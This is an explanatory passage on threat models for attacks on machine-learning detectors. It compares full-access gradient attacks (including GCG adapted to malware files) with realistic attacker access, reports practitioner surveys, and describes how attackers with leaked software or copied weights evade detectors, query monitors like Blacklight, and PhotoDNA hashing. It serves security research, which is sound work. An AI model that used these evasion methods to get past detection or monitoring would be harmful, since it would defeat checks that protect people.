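Developers have reasons to test against attackers who compute gradients, even if few do so today. Cylance, Proofpoint and Apple all exposed information that outsiders weren't supposed to have, and a developer can't easily replace a model each time this happens. A detector that is safe only because nobody has attacked it properly may also fail suddenly when someone does.

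An attacker who lacks a model's gradients may be able to run nearly the same attack as one who has them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adapted GCG, a gradient-based attack on language models, to files. It models a more realistic attacker as one who runs the same search but picks the changes to test at random. In this view, the gradient mainly reduces the number of trials needed. A test that uses gradients can therefore reveal weaknesses that a patient attacker might find without them, although the number of trials may decide whether an attack is worthwhile.

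Eykholt and colleagues think that researchers have taken this assumption too far. They give the example of a published attack on a system that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detector's weights and makes extra requests to disguise the improper one. The disguising requests always escaped detection when the attacker knew the whole week's log of requests, but only 25% of the time when the attacker knew 30% of it.

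Even 30% is far more than a staff member would normally know. An average week had 82,498 requests, so 30% is about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140, or less than 0.2% of the log. The estimate leaves out requests the doctor sees colleagues make, but those could hardly raise the total to 24,700. An attacker with help from the hospital's technical staff might know more, but could then probably bypass the detector altogether.

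They also object that the usual assumptions rule out ordinary security measures, such as watching for suspicious queries, because reviewers expect the attacker to know about and get around them. As a result, researchers may reject a defence that would stop most real attackers.

The two sides are answering different questions, so they disagree less than it seems. A test with full access measures how weak the model is, while the access real attackers have affects how much a company should spend on fixing it. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies to deal with common threats first.

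### What practitioners report

Estimates of attackers' actual access come mostly from the people who build these systems. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 of them and asked whether outsiders could access the training data, model, inputs or outputs in one of their projects.

Companies generally let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or do neither. Laboratory studies mostly test the two corresponding kinds of attacker, those who can query the model and those who have only a surrogate model. But Grosse and colleagues found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. Access to models and training data was often restricted, and published query attacks assumed more queries than was practical. They still concluded that every type of attack they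 considered, including evasion with and without access to the weights, was possible against some of the systems, partly because some attacks need few queries.

Practitioners' models also often used fewer input features than the models researchers study. With fewer features, an attacker needs fewer queries to estimate a gradient but can combine fewer small changes.

The survey has important limits. Grosse and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups. The answers describe the access that companies mean to give, which may be less than attackers actually have. In early 2019, for example, someone at Proofpoint might have said that outsiders couldn't see the filter's scores. The survey also left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about the many products that now rely on another company's language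 model.

Practitioners' lack of concern is weaker evidence than their reports about access. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise four earlier studies that questioned practitioners, and conclude that practitioners treat these attacks as a low priority. In one of the studies, from 2020, most of the 28 companies didn't know how they would respond to an attack. People who aren't looking for adversarial examples are unlikely to notice them, and so unlikely to report many.

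### Open weights and models on users' devices

When a developer publishes a model's weights or installs the model on customers' devices, a realistic attacker comes much closer to having full access. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps that use machine learning, which found that 41% did nothing to protect their models. An attacker can copy the weights from such an app. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that secret models are also partly exposed when companies fine-tune them from public ones.

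An attacker with a private copy of the model's weights can also defeat defences that watch for suspicious queries, by sending only the finished image. Eykholt and colleagues simulated an attacker who instead sent every step of a PGD attack to a service protected by the Blacklight detector. Only 7 of 100 images fooled an adversarially trained model before Blacklight detected the attack.

An attacker who has a system's software can test it privately even if its design is unpublished. Microsoft has never disclosed how PhotoDNA, its widely used tool for recognising illegal images, calculates its hashes. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used leaked software to run it as often as they liked, and found different pictures with nearly the same hash after about 25,000 to 131,000 calculations. Microsoft could not have limited or recorded these queries.

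An attacker still can't learn about the rest of the system from the weights. Under Apple's proposal, a single NeuralHash match would not have exposed anyone's photographs. Apple could have decrypted and reviewed them only after a minimum number of matches, and the check for that minimum would have run partly on its own servers. An attacker who copied the model from a phone would therefore have lacked access to part of what decided the outcome.
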